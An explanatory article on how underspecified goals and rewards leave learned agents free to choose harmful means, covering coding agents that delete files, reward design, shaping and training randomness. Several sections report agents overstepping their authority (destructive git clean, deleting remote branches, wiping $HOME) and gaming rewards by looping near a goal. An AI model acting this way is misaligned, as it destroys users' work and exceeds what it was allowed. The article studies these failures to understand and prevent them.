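# Underspecified goals and the means that learned agents use to achieve them

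## Goals, means and policies

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The people who build or use one usually describe the outcome they want ("reach the exit", "clear the old build files") and leave the agent to work out how to get there. This is the main reason to use an agent, since someone who had to specify every step could write an ordinary program instead. But it also means the agent can produce the outcome in a way nobody wanted. Researchers study this problem in the numerical rewards they use to train agents and in the instructions that users type. Psychologists and philosophers have studied a related case in people, who decide to pick up a cup without deciding what each muscle will do.

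### One instruction, several commands

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to clear the old build files from a project folder. Build files are what a compiler produces from source code, and programmers often delete them because they take up space and can be regenerated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. A language model proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn is complete.

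Besides the source code, this folder holds three things. There are the build files, which the programmer has told the version-control program Git to ignore. There is a settings file with a password in it, which Git also ignores, so that nobody shares the password by accident. And there is a page of notes that the programmer wrote this morning and has not yet added to Git. Here is what four ordinary clean-up commands do to them, assuming that the project defines `make clean` in the usual way:

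| Command | Build files | Settings file | New notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean -fd` | keeps | keeps | deletes |
| `git clean -fdX` | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| `git clean -fdx` | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| `make clean` | deletes | keeps | keeps |

Three of the four clear the build files, but two of those three also delete something the programmer typed by hand. The command that spares the notes differs from the one that deletes them only in the case of one letter. Git's manual recommends the capital X to people who want to "rebuild everything from scratch, but keep manually created files". That advice is sound in most folders but bad in this one, because the password file is on the ignore list. Git checks only that list and has no record of who made an ignored file, so it deletes the password file along with the build files.

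GNU's conventions for makefiles (the files that hold a project's build commands) include further variants. `mostlyclean` may leave a few files that people rarely want to recompile, and `distclean` also removes whatever the program's configuration step created.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety document for a coding model, describes this hazard. An instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run `git clean -xfd`, or `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a programmer describes giving OpenAI's coding agent Codex full access and asking it to clean out generated files and build outputs. The programmer lost a small folder outside the scope of the request and suspects that the wording of the prompt was the cause.

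### Policies, rewards and returns

A **policy** is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. A policy that always picks the same action in a given state is a special case of this definition. In most current agents, the policy is a trained neural network. For the coding agent, the situation is the text it has received so far, including the instruction, and an action is the next command.

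Reinforcement learning shapes a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a **reward**, which is just a number, and training adjusts the network so that actions leading to higher totals become more likely. The total is the **return**:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it because it keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and because most people prefer a good thing sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) starts with a simpler version that adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Since both the surroundings and the policy may involve chance, the aim in either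 version is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

For example, a robot might get a reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a building and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it arrives at step 10, its return is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it arrives at step 20, the return is about 0.12. The discount therefore favours speed, even though the designer never asked for it. The return depends only on when the robot arrives, so two routes that take the same number of steps give the same return, even if the robot knocks over a chair on one of them.

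"Reach the exit" is a **task-level goal**, which describes the desired outcome but not the steps to reach it. The **means** are the actions, route and tools the agent uses to get there, and the side effects it causes. A **side effect** is a change the agent causes that is not part of the stated goal. Many side effects are harmless, such as a line in a log file. Whether a change counts as a side effect depends on how someone stated the goal. If the programmer had asked for an empty folder, the loss of the notes would have been part of the goal.

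A goal can leave the means open, but a policy has to give an action, or a probability distribution over actions, in every situation. So when a goal allows several means, something other than the goal determines which one the agent uses.

### Three places where a goal sits

In the build-file case, "the goal" could refer to any of three things: the intention of the programmer or of the company that designed the agent, the reward that the company used in training, or the instruction that the programmer types at run time.

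The reward, the instruction and the intention influence an agent at different times, and any two of them can call for different behavior. The reward shaped the network's weights during training, perhaps months earlier, and the programmer never sees it. The instruction is input to a policy that has already been trained. The intention affects the agent only to the extent that someone expressed it in the reward or the instruction, or that the agent can infer it from context.

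*Intention and reward.* OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during a task. It changed the training so that a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model received positive reinforcement for leaving them alone. OpenAI probably already wanted its models to protect users' work, but the reward did not reflect this until the training changed.

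Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the instruction could also be read to include those on the server, where deletion was irreversible.

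A user might write "ask me before you delete anything you are unsure about" to an agent whose training rewarded finished tasks and gave nothing for a well-placed question. The instruction matches the user's intention but conflicts with habits the agent learned from that reward. Ji and colleagues argue that rewards for completion select for this bias towards acting. How far a clear instruction can override the bias is an empirical question.

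Intentions can also conflict with each other, because the designer and the user are usually different people. A designer may want a careful check when the user wants to get on with the job. For example, Claude Code by default stops to ask before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and over time many of them stop looking closely at what they approve.

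### Underspecified and misspecified goals

A goal is **underspecified** when several means, or several readings of the goal, are equally good by its standard. Suppose the training reward is 1 if no build files remain in the folder and 0 otherwise. Then `make clean` and `git clean -fdx` both earn 1, even though only the second deletes the programmer's notes and settings.

A goal is **misspecified** when an unintended means scores higher on it than the intended one. Suppose the reward is instead the number of megabytes freed, and a folder with 250 megabytes of the programmer's recordings sits next to 400 megabytes of build files. Clearing only the build files earns 400, but wiping everything earns 650.

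The difference matters because it changes the effect of better training. An agent trained on the pass-or-fail reward may turn out fine, since that reward gives it no reason to prefer the destructive command. An agent trained on megabytes freed does have a reason, and better training makes it more likely to delete the recordings. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent scores well by a means that the designer or user did not intend, or reward hacking if the measure is a reward. Fixing an underspecified goal requires a way to choose between means that score equally well, while fixing a misspecified goal requires a different measure.

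A discount can easily turn a reward that ranks careful and careless work equally into one that ranks careless work higher, though. For example, an agent with a pass-or-fail reward and a discount of 0.9 might choose between deleting files at once and first running `git clean -n`, which only lists what Git would delete. Deleting at once earns 1, while checking first delays the reward by a step and earns 0.9. Without the discount, both would earn 1. The designer may have added the discount only to keep the sum of rewards finite.

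Instructions can also be underspecified or misspecified. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified if it leaves out something the agent must know to proceed safely: which operation to perform, on which object, or how far to take it. "Clear the old build files" leaves all three unclear. "Clear" could mean delete or archive, "old" could mean last month's files or everything before today's, and the user hasn't said whether to stop at the compiler's output. Their definitions also distinguish two errors that can follow. An agent that deletes today's build instead of last month's has chosen the wrong target, while one that runs `git clean -fdx` deletes the right files but exceeds the scope by deleting others too. An instruction such as "delete everything that Git isn't tracking" is misspecified if the user has forgotten about this morning's untracked notes, because an agent that follows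 it literally has to delete them.

### Two senses of "unintended"

People who report these accidents say that the agent did something unintended, and the word covers two different claims.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, gives a usable criterion for deciding whether the designer or user intended an agent's act. An outcome counts as unintended if nobody explicitly requested it, a careful and competent agent could have done the task without it, it violates a normal expectation about safety or context, and it came about through a plausible misreading, an overgeneralization or an excessive use of the control that the user handed over. Harmless choices about how to do the task don't count if they are within the authority the user gave. For example, a user may well have asked the agent to delete generated temporary files, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder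 is excessive.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more formal definition in *Overeager Coding Agents*. An act is overeager if the request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the system or reads from a location that the testers listed in advance as sensitive. In their example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the last, `.env.old`, is the only remaining copy of a set of production passwords. The request authorizes deleting only the trash. They point out that an agent can overstep here even when there is no reward to game. Both definitions compare the act with what the user wanted or authorized, and neither depends on what was going on inside the agent.

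The other claim is that the agent itself did not intend the act. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes in its list of reasons an agent might do something dangerous. In overeager behaviour, the agent understands what the user wants but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, for instance by deleting something it judged to be in the way. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what it is touching and treats a shared resource as a private test copy.

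An agent that deletes `.env.old` because the name looks stale intends the deletion, in whatever sense the word applies to software, even though the user doesn't. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 deleted files in July 2026 for a different reason, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2026) by Thibault Sottiaux, who Techzine says leads the Codex team. Most often the model was running with full access and without a sandbox, the barrier that confines an agent to its own workspace. It tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that normally points to the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, but by "an honest mistake" it deleted `$HOME` instead. On that account, neither the user nor the agent intended the loss.

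An agent can also fail to do what it intended and still achieve the user's goal. For example, a user wants last month's build files deleted, and the agent tries to move them to an archive but gets the destination wrong and erases them.

Whether an agent misunderstood the goal or made a mistake while pursuing it matters more for correcting the agent than for preventing the damage. Anthropic says its own safeguard is meant to block a dangerous action whatever the reason behind it. A clearer statement of what the user wanted might have protected the password file, but it would have done little to protect the home folder, where the model apparently had the right aim and lost track of what a variable pointed to.

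However, it is not clear that an agent can "judge" or "mean" something as a person does. When applied to people, these words assume that the person intends an outcome and automatic processes fill in the movements. A neural network may not have this division, and "honest mistake" may not describe anything in it beyond a wrong output.

Three questions remain. When, if ever, does a stated goal determine the means? When it doesn't, what does, given that a policy always does something in particular? And does the human distinction between intention and automatic movement help explain what trained agents do, or does it only supply words that don't fit them?

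## Why a reward can leave the means open

A goal determines the means if exactly one way of acting achieves it best. When the goal is a reward, reinforcement learning theory defines "best" precisely enough to check this with arithmetic and, in small examples, to count all the best ways of acting.

### Ties at the top

The **value** of a policy in a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy from then on. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, define an **optimal policy** as one with the highest value at the initial state. The highest achievable values, written V⋆, obey an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

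V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V⋆(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. In words, the best value available in a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

The equation has only one solution for V⋆, but several actions can reach the maximum in the same state. An agent that picks any of them, or chooses among them at random, is still optimal, so there can be more than one optimal policy.

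An agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one and gets a reward only on arrival. Every shortest path has four moves right and four down, and the order of the moves doesn't affect the return. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, count 70 such paths, and 3,432 on an 8 by 8 grid. In 16 of the 25 squares on the smaller grid, both "right" and "down" are optimal, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies do equally well from every square. From the starting corner, these policies trace only the 70 shortest paths.

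On an empty grid, nobody would care which path the agent took. If someone has just painted the floor of the central square, the path matters, but the 36 paths that cross the square still earn the same reward as the other 34. Tied policies are usually more than trivial variants of one plan. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) states that multiple optimal policies are typically different strategies, which visit different states or take different actions.

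### The flower bed

Suppose an agent has to walk through a garden to a gate. It receives a reward of 1 only when it gets there, discounted by 0.9 for each step after the first. A paved path takes six steps, and so does another route whose third step lands on a flower bed. Both routes are worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59049 and both are optimal, so any preference a trained agent has between them must come from the training process.

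If the route over the flower bed is shortened to five steps, it is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and every optimal policy tramples the flowers. Only the length of the path has changed, and the reward still contains nothing about flowers. By the definitions in the previous section, the reward was underspecified in the first garden and is misspecified in this one.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may give no weight to the rest. An agent might then cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Here the advantage is a single step, worth 0.06561.

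The designer could charge the agent for stepping on the bed. The charge falls on the third step, where the discount shrinks it by a factor of 0.81, so it has to exceed 0.06561 / 0.81 = 0.081 to make the paved path better. At exactly 0.081 the two routes tie again. The threshold moves with the discount and with the layout of the garden:

| Steps on paved path | Steps over the bed | Discount | Penalty needed |
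|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.9 | anything above 0 |
| 6 | 5 | none | anything above 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.99 | above 0.0098 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.9 | above 0.081 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 | above 0.332 |

A penalty of 0.1 protects the flowers in every row but the last. When the paths take six and five steps, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the penalty needed to protect the flowers about eightfold. Other incidental terms also matter. For example, if each attempt were limited to five steps, the six-step path would earn nothing.

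A reward fixes the means for an exactly optimal agent whenever there is no tie between policies. If the reward for each state were drawn at random from a continuous range, two policies that visit the states in different proportions would tie with probability zero. But designers typically write rewards that are 0 almost everywhere and 1 at the end, which makes ties common. A discount or a time limit then breaks many of these ties, and so fixes the means even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

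### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer who knows which means are acceptable might hope to write a reward for exactly those. The reward hypothesis, usually credited to Richard Sutton, encourages this hope. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, checked how far this is true for the standard kind of reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on anything that happened earlier. They also needed an account of what a task is, apart from any reward, and proposed these:

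- a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that keep off the flowers;
- an ordering of policies, for instance with the paved path above the flower bed and the flower bed above never setting out;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions. This can express a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty".

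A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal and every other policy scores lower. It expresses an ordering if the returns follow that order. A reward can express the flower-bed task, since any penalty above 0.081 works. But Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has the form of the logical function XOR, "one or the other but not both". For instance, a robot might pass two plant beds in turn and have to water exactly one, no matter which. Its state records only which bed it is at. Watering the first bed adds x to the return, and watering the second adds y. Watering only the second must earn more than watering neither (y > 0), but watering only the first must earn more than watering both (x > x + y), so y would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

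A Markov reward cannot express this task because it scores each choice only in the state where the robot makes it, while the task depends on how two choices combine. Abel and colleagues mention a simpler-sounding task with the same problem, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction is fine. The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. If the state also records whether the robot has already watered a bed, the reward can be positive for the first watering and negative for the second.

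A weaker standard allows acceptable policies to score differently as long as each beats every unacceptable one. Some tasks meet only this standard. Suppose the robot may water at most one bed, and the designer doesn't care whether it waters the first, the second or neither. If all three are to tie, x and y must both be 0, and then watering both beds ties as well. Setting x and y to −1 puts watering both at the bottom, as the designer wanted, but it also ranks watering neither bed above watering one, although the designer had no preference among the three acceptable options.

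These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether any reward expressed each set. In nearly all their settings, no reward expressed some of the sets, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. The algorithm is useful to designers because it runs in polynomial time and returns either a suitable reward or the result that none exists.

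They also tested the algorithm on a well-known textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They declared two very cautious policies acceptable. Next to the fire, both policies have the agent move at right angles to the direction of progress until a slip carries it forward. An agent trained on the algorithm's reward learned to match one of these policies. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, agents learned policies that were close to the acceptable ones but did not match them, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal. A designer could easily believe that +1 and −1 only expressed "reach the goal and stay out of the fire", but those values also set how much risk to take near the fire.

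Another of their theorems shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. The gardens in the table are a mild case, since a penalty of 0.4 would work in every row. When no penalty is large enough to work in every environment, the designer has to know in advance which one the agent will face.

A Markov reward can represent a preference only if the preference satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about delay. Bowling and colleagues showed this in 2023, and Abel and Ho restate it in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). One of the classical axioms requires that any two options be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable options. A designer who cannot say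 how many minutes a bed of tulips is worth still has to enter a number, and leaving flowers out of the reward amounts to entering zero.

### When a bigger penalty makes things worse

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a small case in which penalties fail altogether. An agent should maximize its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The first of its two actions always fails, because it passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. The second avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it traps the agent in one forever. The second action is the right choice for any p below 1.

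Suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount is 0.8 per step and each step in a bad state gives a reward of −r. The sure bump gives −r at once and the goal one step later, for a total of 0.8 − r. On the risky route, an agent that gets stuck receives −r at every step, for a discounted total of −r × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = −5r. If the agent gets stuck with probability p, the route is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr on average.

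| Slip probability p | Sure bump | Risky route | Risky route is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 − r | 0.72 − 0.5r | r is above 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 − r | 0.56 − 1.5r | never, for any positive r |

At a slip probability of 0.3, raising the penalty puts the right action's expected return even further below the alternative's. The designer cared about whether the agent ever entered a bad state, but the return penalizes the discounted time it spends in one. A 0.3 probability of being stuck forever adds up to more of that time, on average, than one certain bump.

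A reward function can create the right incentives here if it penalizes only the bad state on the sure route, with any penalty r above 0.24. Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function can, but their calculation assumes the same penalty for both bad states. To choose this reward, however, the designer must already know which bad state lies on which route, and the reward would suit only this map. The example does show that penalizing every bad state by r is not a safe translation of "avoid bad states".

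They propose instead to state the task in a version of linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of events. The formula here means roughly "no bad state until the goal". A program turns it into extra memory that records whether the agent has hit a bad state, and a single hit counts as permanent failure. The route with the sure bump then has no chance of success, while the risky route has some chance whenever the slip probability p is below 1, so the same formula works for every such p.

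GLTL softens classical temporal logic to make goals written in it learnable. In the classical logic, meeting a demand such as "stay in the good state forever" can depend on whether some probability is exactly 1 or just under it, and no fixed number of trials can settle that. In GLTL, each such demand has a constant chance of expiring at every step, much as a discount shrinks distant rewards.

### Changing the reward but not the optimum

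Very different rewards can also make the same policies optimal. This matters in practice because designers often add intermediate rewards, a technique called reward shaping, to guide an agent that would otherwise have no reward to learn from until it reached the gate.

A careless hint can easily teach the agent the wrong policy. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 for every step that brings the agent closer to the gate and gives no penalty for steps away from it. One step short of the gate, finishing earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, because the bonus comes one step later, and the agent can repeat this forever for a total of 0.27 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. The optimal policy is therefore to pace in front of the gate. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a real case in which an agent learning to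 ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, because it got a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel:

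(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and the optimal policies stay optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop may well give a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

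In a task that ends, designers usually set the potential of the final state to zero as a safeguard. Suppose a designer mistakenly gives the gate a potential of −2 and the starting point a potential of 0. The last step then adds 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, which outweighs the reward of 1, so the agent does better by never arriving.

The same cancellation means that this kind of shaping cannot protect the flowers. Suppose the flower bed has a potential of −0.5 and every other place has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the bed now brings a penalty of 0.45, well above the threshold of 0.081, but stepping off earns a reward of 0.5. After discounting, the penalty is 0.81 × 0.45 = 0.3645 and the reward is 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.3645, so the return for the route over the bed is still 0.6561.

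Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added term can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment, except one that only rescales the reward by a positive factor. A hint that is safe in every environment therefore cannot change which means are optimal. A designer who adds a term that does, such as a real penalty for trampling, is changing the goal, and the new term needs as much thought as the original goal did.

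### Reading a reward off behaviour

If many rewards make the same policy optimal, an observer cannot tell which of them an optimal agent has by watching it act. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell acknowledged the problem in the 2000 paper that introduced the field.

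Suppose an observer sees the agent take the paved path even though crossing the flower bed would save a step. The reward might include a penalty of 0.1 for trampling, a penalty of 10, or no penalty but a bonus for walking on paving stones. If the two routes are equally long, the reward might not depend on the flowers at all, and the agent might have taken the paved path by chance. These rewards lead to different behavior in other gardens. In the garden where the paved path takes ten steps, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 tramples the flowers and one with a penalty of 10 does not, although both took the paved path in the first garden.

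An agent's mistakes can help reveal the size of the penalty. Many methods assume that the agent is noisily optimal, meaning that it picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. Such an agent would take the two routes about equally often if the penalty barely exceeded 0.081, and would almost never trample if the penalty were 10. Skalse and Abate's other paper of that year, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, states that even a complete record of the agent's choices leaves two things undetermined: potential shaping, and changes to the reward for different next states that average out under the environment's probabilities. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in that environment, so this ambiguity may not matter there. A larger worry is that real people don't err in the way these models assume, and Skalse and Abate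 find that even a very mild mismatch can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Policies that are nearly optimal

The discussion so far assumes an exactly optimal agent, but trained agents seldom are. For them, the relevant set contains every policy whose value is close enough to the best. Shihab and colleagues define "close enough" as a fixed gap, V⋆ − V ≤ ε, while Milani Fard and Pineau allow a fixed percentage loss. The choice matters because potential-based shaping shifts all values by the same amount, which changes percentage losses but not gaps.

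In the garden where cutting through the flower bed saves a step, the paved path is worth exactly 90% of the best route. An agent that comes within 10% of the best possible value may therefore take either, even though only the route through the flower bed is optimal. The same tolerance also allows any six-step route that tramples more flowers.

Choices that are near-optimal separately may also not be near-optimal together. Suppose the garden has two beds, and walking round each one adds a step. An agent that tramples both arrives in five steps and earns 0.6561. Walking round one bed keeps 90% of that, and walking round both keeps 81%. With a tolerance of 15%, the agent can walk round either bed but not both. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two sets of choices are each near-optimal but their union is not.

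Milani Fard and Pineau also measured how quickly the set of acceptable treatments grows in real data, using a clinical trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression. The reward was 1 if a patient reached remission, and the state combined the stage of treatment with the severity of symptoms, divided into four bands. At the second stage, with no tolerance, each band had one best treatment. With a tolerance of 2%, the bands had four, two, three and two acceptable treatments, which makes 48 different policies for that stage alone. They calculated the tolerance for the worst case, so a doctor could mix these options in any way and stay within 2% of the best expected result. The options would be very different for a patient, since they include talking therapy and various antidepressants with different side effects.

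*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) describes a method that searches for a set of policies that differ from one another as much as possible while each keeps at least a chosen fraction of the optimal value.

For agents that are good but not optimal, a reward usually leaves the means open even where its optimum is unique, so something else has to determine them. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted a person to make the choice. In one of their experiments, people clicked through Wikipedia in search of pages containing a target word, while a program highlighted the words that its near-optimal set allowed, with a tolerance of 10%. For the target "marriage", people with these hints found 2.63 pages on average, against 1.94 for people without hints and 1.88 for the program alone. The hints helped significantly for three of the four targets reported, but not for "animal", where the program itself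 played poorly. People could apply knowledge that the program's model lacked. When an agent acts alone, which near-optimal policy it follows depends on how training went.

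## How training settles on one means

A designer stops training when the score is good enough or the money runs out, and keeps one set of network weights. If many other policies would have scored just as well, parts of the training procedure other than the reward determined which policy the designer got. Designers often choose those parts for convenience.

### Same recipe, different models

Machine learning researchers had already studied underspecification in various forms when D'Amour, Heller and colleagues drew attention to its practical consequences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. They studied models that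 classify or predict, so the "means" here are the input features a model relies on.

In their experiment, they train the same model many times and change only the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They check that the copies score similarly on held-out data, then run stress tests, which change the inputs in a way that would matter in real use.

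They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on the final task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
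| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies differ about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs is a weak predictor of its score on pixelated ones.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports the same pattern in language. The researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. But when a sentence included a profession, some models relied much more than others on the share of women in it. The correlation between a model's answers and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, even though the wording of each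 test sentence determined the answer. More accurate models were hardly more likely to use the stereotype, so good scores did not depend on it.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures built into the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous. A model that diagnoses photographs of these lesions scores best if it uses the ink, so every retrained copy should have the same fault. Training did not require a fault that appears with some random seeds but not others. However, copies can also agree on something the data did not require if they all share a bias, so agreement does not prove that the data caused the fault.

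### What breaks the ties

Agents trained on the same reward can also learn different behavior when only the random seed changes. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 18 simulated movement tasks with ten seeds each. Returns were high, but the policies differed greatly from run to run. When a simulated cheetah had to run, one policy started with a small hop, another walked first, and a third made a medium hop and then a larger jump. A designer can't predict the gait from the seed, and can only find out what else the same reward would have allowed by retraining.

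The random seed can affect the result more than the choice of reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether an agent's reasoning is faithful to its decision to act or abstain, trained agents with two rewards and three seeds for each. Under the accuracy reward, its measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards, so anyone who ran each reward only once could easily have mistaken an effect of the seed for an effect of the reward.

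**Exploration.** An agent learns only from what it tries, so a means that it happens to try early has an advantage. In the garden where the paved path and the route over the flower bed both take six steps and earn about 0.59, suppose the agent starts by picking each route half the time. It learns by a basic policy-gradient method with a step size of 1, which makes whatever it just did more likely in proportion to the return. If its first walk crosses the flowers, it will cross them on the next walk with probability 0.64. After three such walks in a row, the probability is 0.79, even though the paved path would have earned as much. Most current methods compare each return with an estimate of the average, which removes this push once the estimate is accurate, but the estimate is seldom accurate early in training.

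Designers can steer exploration by choosing where practice begins. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) started a simulated robot arm in many positions, such as reaching for an object, touching it, holding it, or with the object already near its goal. They did not specify how the arm should get from one position to another. The trained policy fitted a drawer into a cabinet by flipping the drawer repeatedly and then pushing it in, without ever taking a stable hold of it. To screw in a table leg, it pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip and then twisted. The designers could inspect every starting position before training, but they had to watch the trained policy to discover the flipping.

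**Effort and length costs.** Yin and colleagues also penalized large or abrupt movements. Costs like this and the discount discussed earlier favour smooth or short solutions. They are the easiest influence to identify because the designer writes them down, but their effect on the means is harder to see. Yin and colleagues report that performance hardly depends on the exact weights of the reward terms, but two weightings could succeed equally often with quite different movements.

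**Regularization.** This is a general name for terms that keep a model simple or close to some reference. In reinforcement learning the term is often a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. For a single choice between actions, the best policy under that penalty has the form

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/α)

where Q(a) is the expected return after action a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If two actions have the same Q, the exponential factor is the same for both and the policy keeps the reference's proportions. An agent whose reference crosses the flower bed three times in four will go on doing so. If the reference treats all actions equally, the agent splits its walks evenly between the two routes.

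The penalty also matters when the returns differ slightly. Suppose the route over the bed returns 0.6561, the paved path returns 0.5905, and the reference policy chooses each equally often. The agent tramples the flowers 99.9% of the time with α at 0.01, but only 66% with α at 0.1. The designer can see α in the settings, but it looks like a technical detail there.

Hussing and colleagues used this penalty to make separate runs behave alike. Each agent has two networks that estimate the value of actions, and their method raises α where the two estimates differ. It cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, and all the cheetahs they compared now started with the same wide jump. The strongest setting reduced the return by about 5% with one algorithm and more than 10% with another. The method wouldn't help a designer who disliked the wide jump, because it makes runs more alike without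 taking into account which gait the designer wants.

**Pretraining.** Developers usually start reinforcement learning for a language model from a network that has already learned to predict a large body of text. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested what models carry over from this earlier training. They pretrained small models from scratch on data that included solved mathematics problems in several styles, two using program code and one using ordinary prose. Then they trained the models further on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on style, but the models soon settled on one and largely dropped the others.

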